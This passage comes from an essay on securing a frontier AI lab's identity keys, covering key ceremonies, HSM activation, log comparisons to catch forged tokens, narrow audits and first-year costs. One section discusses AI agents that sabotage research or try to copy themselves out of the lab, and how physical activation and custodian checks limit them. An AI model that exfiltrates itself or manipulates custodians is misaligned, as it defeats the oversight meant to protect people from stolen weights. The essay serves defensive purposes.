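Such a group may recruit a custodian without the custodian realising it. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they are and fit their story to the employee's views. They might tell an engineer who thinks AI is moving too fast that copying a file will help slow it down. Capable states also train people before they apply for sensitive jobs.

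A thief with a forged identity can reach the model weights but still has to copy them out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that store them. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy. A thief whose stolen signing key worked for nine days could take at most 39% of it, unless they also stole the next key. Replacing keys quickly and limiting the outflow therefore work better together.

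### What the frameworks say about identity keys

The summary tables from RAND include several measures that bear on identity:

| Level | Relevant measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Single sign-on, multifactor login, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | A key management system for the keys that encrypt weights; hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
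| SL4 | Hardware protection for monitoring logs; four independent layers |
| SL5 | No alternative way to recover a key; eight independent layers |

Single sign-on reduces the number of ways to log in, but it also makes the identity provider more valuable to a thief. The tables have no separate entry for the identity provider's token-signing key, although RAND cites the Storm-0558 theft as a real attack. It also cites the 2022 breach of Okta, which gave the hacking group Lapsus$ access to 366 companies.

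Thiergart and colleagues come closer to CA practice. They call for two people to approve sensitive operations, especially those on protected models or the keys that guard them. The lab can enforce this through split knowledge or an approval system. When an operation involves model weights, at least one approver must hold the highest staff clearance. The draft also requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3, but only for devices that encrypt traffic between sites.

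Their one control on identification covers AI accelerators, the chips that run the models. Each chip must prove its identity with a key its manufacturer built in, and it accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer therefore holds an identity root that the lab cannot keep in its own safe.

The draft has no specific requirement for token-signing keys. Thiergart and colleagues have so far covered only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect labs to apply most controls from existing high-security baselines too, so the omission does not mean they consider these keys unimportant.

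Related guidance covers neighbouring problems. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends secret key managers for API keys, the credentials programs use to call other services. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the models, and describes how to protect them but doesn't prescribe measures. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists attacks on the access control system itself, including logging in by a less secure method. Getting a help desk to reset an administrator's passkey over the phone would be an example.

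The labs' public accounts of access mostly concern model weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its logins relied on Microsoft's Entra ID and that access to storage holding sensitive weights needed approval from several people. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to weights. Neither announcement identified who held the keys that sign logins.

How far the labs have progressed is also uncertain. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, but noted that no lab had said so publicly.

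### Eight practices, with a verdict on each

| Practice | Verdict | Identity roots it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed generation | Adopt for keys that last years; leave out for monthly keys | Offline root, internal certificate root |
| Offline root | Adopt for workloads; leave out for staff logins to most outside services | Workload issuers, internal CA |
| Validated hardware | Adopt | Every signing key the lab holds |
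| Quorum activation | Adopt for offline keys; adapt for online ones | Offline root, administrator access |
| Physical log of cards and safes | Adopt | Offline root, backups, emergency passkeys |
| Logging on separate systems | Adopt, and compare the logs daily | All |
| Independent audit | Adapt to a narrow scope | Roots that control access to weights |
| Published reports | Adapt: publish the opinion, keep the details private | Roots that the audit covers |

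A lab should generate its long-lived keys in front of witnesses, because key generation is its only chance to show that no hidden copy exists. At least one witness should come from outside the identity team, for example from internal audit. A lab working towards SL5 should treat its code-signing keys the same way. Thiergart and colleagues allow only signed code to run on the accelerators that handle weights, so someone who stole the signing key could get malicious code accepted there.

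A token-signing key that lasts a month is too short-lived to justify its own ceremony, so the lab can hold one ceremony to set up the HSM that generates these keys. At that ceremony, the custodians set the rules against exporting keys. The HSM then generates each month's key automatically.

A key ceremony does not suit KRBTGT, the directory's master secret. The directory's servers create it and copy it among themselves, so the lab cannot keep it in an HSM. The lab should instead replace it on a schedule, twice each time, because the directory also accepts the previous version. It should also keep the model weights on systems that do not trust the directory.

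An offline root is most useful for workloads. Galluzzo and Regenscheid support the idea for logins too, recommending that identity providers sign their published key lists where feasible instead of relying only on HTTPS. However, most outside suppliers' software would not check these signatures.

The lab should build this from existing standards such as SPIFFE. RAND warns that at SL1 and SL2 a homemade authentication system is more likely to add weaknesses than to fix them. It considers more proprietary work justified from SL3 upward, provided the work builds on well-established foundations.

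FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is a sensible minimum for hardware that holds signing keys. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether it is enough against a state attacker, even for network encryptors. They require two encryptors from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

A lab could apply the same idea to its offline root by creating one root key in each of two manufacturers' HSMs and having its services require both signatures, so a thief would have to defeat both products. The lab would need a second set of cards and procedures, and could not sign anything new while either device was out of service. I would reserve this for the root that governs access to weights, and a lab below SL4 can reasonably do without it.

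A quorum should activate the offline root each time the lab uses it. For online keys, the lab should require two people to approve changes, but not individual signatures. These changes include adding a signing certificate, trusting another identity provider, altering the HSM's rules and resetting an administrator's passkey. They are rare enough that a second person can read each request carefully.

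Custodians also need closer vetting than most staff. Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen people with the highest clearance every 13 months. They doubt that a private company's checks can expose a well-prepared spy, which is one reason they require two people.

The lab can limit backups of its root key more strictly than a public CA can. A CA that loses its root may wait years for browsers to accept a new one, whereas a lab can install a new root on its own machines. One backup under a separate restore quorum should therefore be enough. A lab at SL5 might keep none, in line with RAND's SL5 measure against alternative ways to recover keys, and accept the work of replacing the root if the key is lost.

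The physical log is the cheapest practice on the list. The lab keeps a bound book beside each safe, and two people sign for every opening and record the bag numbers and the reason. The book should also cover any emergency administrator passkeys in the safe. Every quarter, someone who is not a custodian compares the book with the door records and the HSM's log. DigiNotar could not produce such a record, and investigators could not rule out misuse of most of its keys.

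### Catching a forged token by counting

Separate logs matter most for keys that sign all day. The hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff and 50,000 workloads needs about 1.3 million signatures a day. If the HSM signs only tokens but counts 1,300,040 signatures on a day when the identity provider records 1,300,000 tokens, someone may have obtained 40 signatures without going through the identity provider.

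If a thief copies the key and signs tokens elsewhere, the HSM's count does not change. The lab can still find the forged tokens by checking the serial value of each token its services accepted against the identity provider's log, because the forged tokens' values will be missing from it.

| How the intruder gets a token | HSM's count against provider's log | Accepted serial values against provider's log |
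|---|---|---|
| Sends requests directly to the HSM | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Signs elsewhere with a copied key | Match | Mismatch |
| Resets someone's passkey and logs in as them | Match | Match |

The third case needs a different alarm, such as one for any passkey reset on an administrator's account. The comparisons also fail if the intruder can add false entries to the provider's log, so the identity administrators must not be able to edit the stored copies. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require tamper-resistant logs of token events, and RAND adds hardware protection for monitoring logs at SL4.

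Many outside services do not report the serial values they accept, so the lab should start with the services that can access the model weights, which it is more likely to run itself.

### Why a software account cannot activate the offline key

If an HSM is set to require physical activation, someone must insert a card in its reader and enter a PIN on its keypad. Software can't insert the card, so malware, an AI agent or someone with only an employee's stolen account can't activate the HSM. This protection doesn't depend on identifying who is behind a request.

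This protection is especially relevant to labs that use AI agents for their own research. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for labs close to automating AI research, where models generate and run experiments. They treat a model that sabotages work or tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider, although their draft has no controls specific to that threat. Even if an agent had an engineer's permissions and found every password the engineer had stored, it could not activate the key.

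The protection depends on how the lab sets up the equipment. Custodians have to take the cards away afterwards, since a card left in the reader removes the barrier, as apparently happened at DigiNotar. They also have to enter PINs on the HSM's keypad, because malware could record PINs typed on a laptop. Some manufacturers sell equipment that lets custodians present their cards from another city. This is convenient in an emergency, but it makes activation possible over a network, so the lab should turn the feature off for the offline root. Clicking "approve" on two laptops also doesn't show that two custodians are physically present.

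Requiring custodians to be present controls when the key can sign, but not what it signs. An intruder or an agent could alter the file the custodians bring into the room, or persuade them that an extra certificate is routine. Custodians therefore still need to check names, dates and hashes before each signature.

An online token-signing key has to respond to software, so physical activation does not protect it. Its protection has to come from short lifetimes, narrow permissions and the log comparisons. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that additional guidance tailored to AI agents will follow the NIST draft on tokens.

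### When the lab rents its identity provider

A lab that rents its identity provider never has the token-signing key, so it cannot run a ceremony for that key, but it can write some of a ceremony's protections into the contract. The first four terms below follow the draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, which binds a private lab's supplier only if the parties agree to it.

| Contract term | Evidence the lab can ask for |
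|---|---|
| The signing key stays in an HSM | An auditor's report that names the token-signing service |
| The key works for this lab alone and lasts no more than three months | The supplier's published public keys, compared over time and with another customer's |
| The lab receives logs of its tokens automatically | A monthly comparison with the lab's own records |
| The supplier can end sessions after a suspected theft | A yearly drill |
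| The supplier reports a suspected key theft within a fixed number of hours | The time taken in the same drill |

A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract, especially if it serves thousands of customers from one system. The lab should then at least find out which terms the supplier already meets. A clean SOC 2 report may not show this.

The lab still has its own identity roots, including its administrators' accounts, the help desk's reset procedure, the internal CA, the directory and the workload issuers. The verdicts in the table apply to these roots no matter who runs the login system.

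The lab can also ensure that the supplier's key alone isn't enough to access the weights. The service that guards them could require both a token from the supplier and a certificate from the lab's own CA. The certificate's private key would stay in a chip in the employee's laptop. A thief with the supplier's signing key could forge the token but not the certificate.

This is one way to build the two independent layers that RAND lists at SL3, if no single administrator can issue both proofs. For a lab that rents its identity provider, I think it is more valuable than any contract term, because it still works if the supplier hides or misses a theft.

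### A narrow outside audit

A lab can have an outsider examine its keys without a full CA audit. VikingCloud, a security company that ran a public CA, had BDO USA report on its key management alone in November 2025. The examination covered 15 keys held in Chicago and Dallas over the year to 31 August 2025. VikingCloud had generated all 15 on the same day in August 2023, and the report identifies each by the hash of its public key.

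BDO USA gave its opinion on claims by VikingCloud's management that the company had disclosed and followed its rules for managing keys, and that authorised people had backed up, stored and recovered the keys under multi-person control in a secure place. The auditors compared the detailed key logs with the disclosed rules and industry standards. As at Let's Encrypt's ceremony, they also tested the controls over the keys, their backups and the means of access.

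Three features of VikingCloud's audit suit a lab. The list of hashes identifies exactly which keys the auditor examined. It also works for keys without certificates, which include many token-signing keys. The auditor judged VikingCloud against the company's own written rules, seven versions of which applied during the year, so a lab would have to write down its rules before hiring an auditor.

The model's two claims cover only the custody of the keys, and BDO USA gave no opinion on what the keys had signed. This is too narrow, because the intruder at DigiNotar misused keys that apparently never left their HSM. A lab should add a third claim, that every activation of the offline root matches a planned session and every signature matches an approved request. The auditor can test this by comparing the script, the safe book, the HSM's log and the output files.

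Evidence of custody may also become useful in ways the lab did not plan. In October 2025, VikingCloud agreed to sell its CA business to SSL.com and to transfer its root keys by the end of March 2026. A buyer would want to know who had handled those keys, and an auditor's report is better evidence than the seller's own account.

The lab should show the full report to its board and to any outside evaluator it works with. Thiergart and colleagues let a lab's own security chief certify its secure rooms, but list as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. An outside opinion on the keys would avoid that doubt.

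Whether the lab should publish its reports is less clear-cut. A public CA publishes its reports because strangers' browsers rely on its root, while the systems that rely on the lab's keys are mostly its own. The public still has an interest, since stolen weights could harm people who have no dealings with the lab. A short published opinion that states its scope and dates would serve that interest, but it should leave out custodians' names, safe locations and equipment details.

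An outside audit would not necessarily cover key custody under either the recent federal accord or a state audit law. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Key custody is an internal control in the ordinary sense, so an auditor could examine it under the accord, but nothing in that description requires anyone to include it.

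The same issue would arise under Illinois SB 315 if it required an auditor to check a developer against the developer's own safety framework. The auditor would then have reason to examine key custody only if the framework described it. In either case, a lab can give its auditor that reason by writing its key rules into the documents the auditor uses.

### A first year

The invented lab runs its own identity provider and has 40 services that can read weights. It limits its first year to those services. The figures in the table are estimates for planning:

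| Month | Task | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Inventory of identity roots | 45 |
| 3 | Write and rehearse the script; choose custodians | 10 |
| 4 | Generation ceremony | 12 |
| 6, 9 and 12 | Quarterly signing sessions | 9 |
| 8 | Recovery drill | 6 |
| 10 | Emergency replacement test | 20 |
| 12 | Work with the outside auditor | 10 |
| | **Total** | **112** |

At $1,000 a day, the staff time costs $112,000. That excludes hardware, the auditor's fee, and the engineering work to make the 40 services check the new root. The engineering may well cost more than everything else combined.

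Three people spend 15 days each on the inventory. For each root, they record who can make it sign, who can copy it, who can replace it, when it last changed and which services accept it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a similar list that gives each key's type, purpose, location and expected lifetime. Checking who can replace each root is the most likely to turn up surprises, such as a contractor who can still add a signing certificate. The lab removes that access at once, without waiting for the ceremony.

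In the ceremony, the custodians create the offline root and certify an online CA for the workloads that reach the weights. They also sign 13 weekly key sets for staff logins to the 40 services. Before leaving, they restore the backup into a spare HSM and compare the hashes. In each later session, which takes half a day, they sign the next quarter's key sets.

In the recovery drill, the organiser picks one custodian at random and declares them unreachable. The others travel to the second site, open the safe and restore the root key from its backup to a spare HSM. They sign a dummy file that no service would accept, check the signature against the root's public key and erase the spare HSM. Because the drill uses the real root key, the team needs the same witnesses and records as in any other session.

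For the emergency test, the security team announces a simulated theft of the online CA's key. Staff have to gather a quorum, revoke that CA and certify a new one. They then keep trying the old CA's certificates until all 40 services reject them.

Suppose the quorum meets after 20 hours and signing takes another two. Thirty-eight services then reject the old certificates within a day, but two others take five days because an engineer has to change a setting. The lab's actual recovery time is almost six days, regardless of the time stated in its plan. It can shorten this by fixing the two services, or by arranging in advance to disconnect them in a real emergency.

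### Should the money go elsewhere first?

A security chief could reasonably object that a thief has easier routes than forging a signature, such as phishing an administrator. Passkeys would make phishing much harder, short-lived tokens would limit the use of a stolen one, and better detection would help against nearly every attack. RAND places hardware login keys at SL2 and approval by several people at SL3, and generally advises organisations to complete one level before investing in the next. If most labs are still finishing SL2, building a ceremony room looks premature.

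The objection is right that a lab whose administrators can still log in with a password and a text message should fix that before it buys a safe for its keys.

But those measures leave a gap that a state-backed group could use. Passkeys and a one-hour limit on tokens do nothing against someone who can use the signing key, and finding a forged token requires the log comparisons. RAND makes the general point that investing more against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

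Waiting could also leave the lab short of time, because it has to change its services before they will check an offline root, which can take months. RAND accepts that an organisation with only a few years to reach a higher level may need to start on the slow measures early. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time to work through the levels one by one.

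The answer also depends on the lab's size. The 112 staff days are about half a year's work for one person, and a lab of 5,000 people can do this alongside passkeys and monitoring. In a lab of 60 people with three security engineers, the same work would take up about a sixth of those engineers' year. That lab should rent its identity provider, give every administrator a passkey, require a second proof for access to weights, and keep a logbook beside its safe. It can put off the offline root until it has weights that a state would go to this much trouble to steal.
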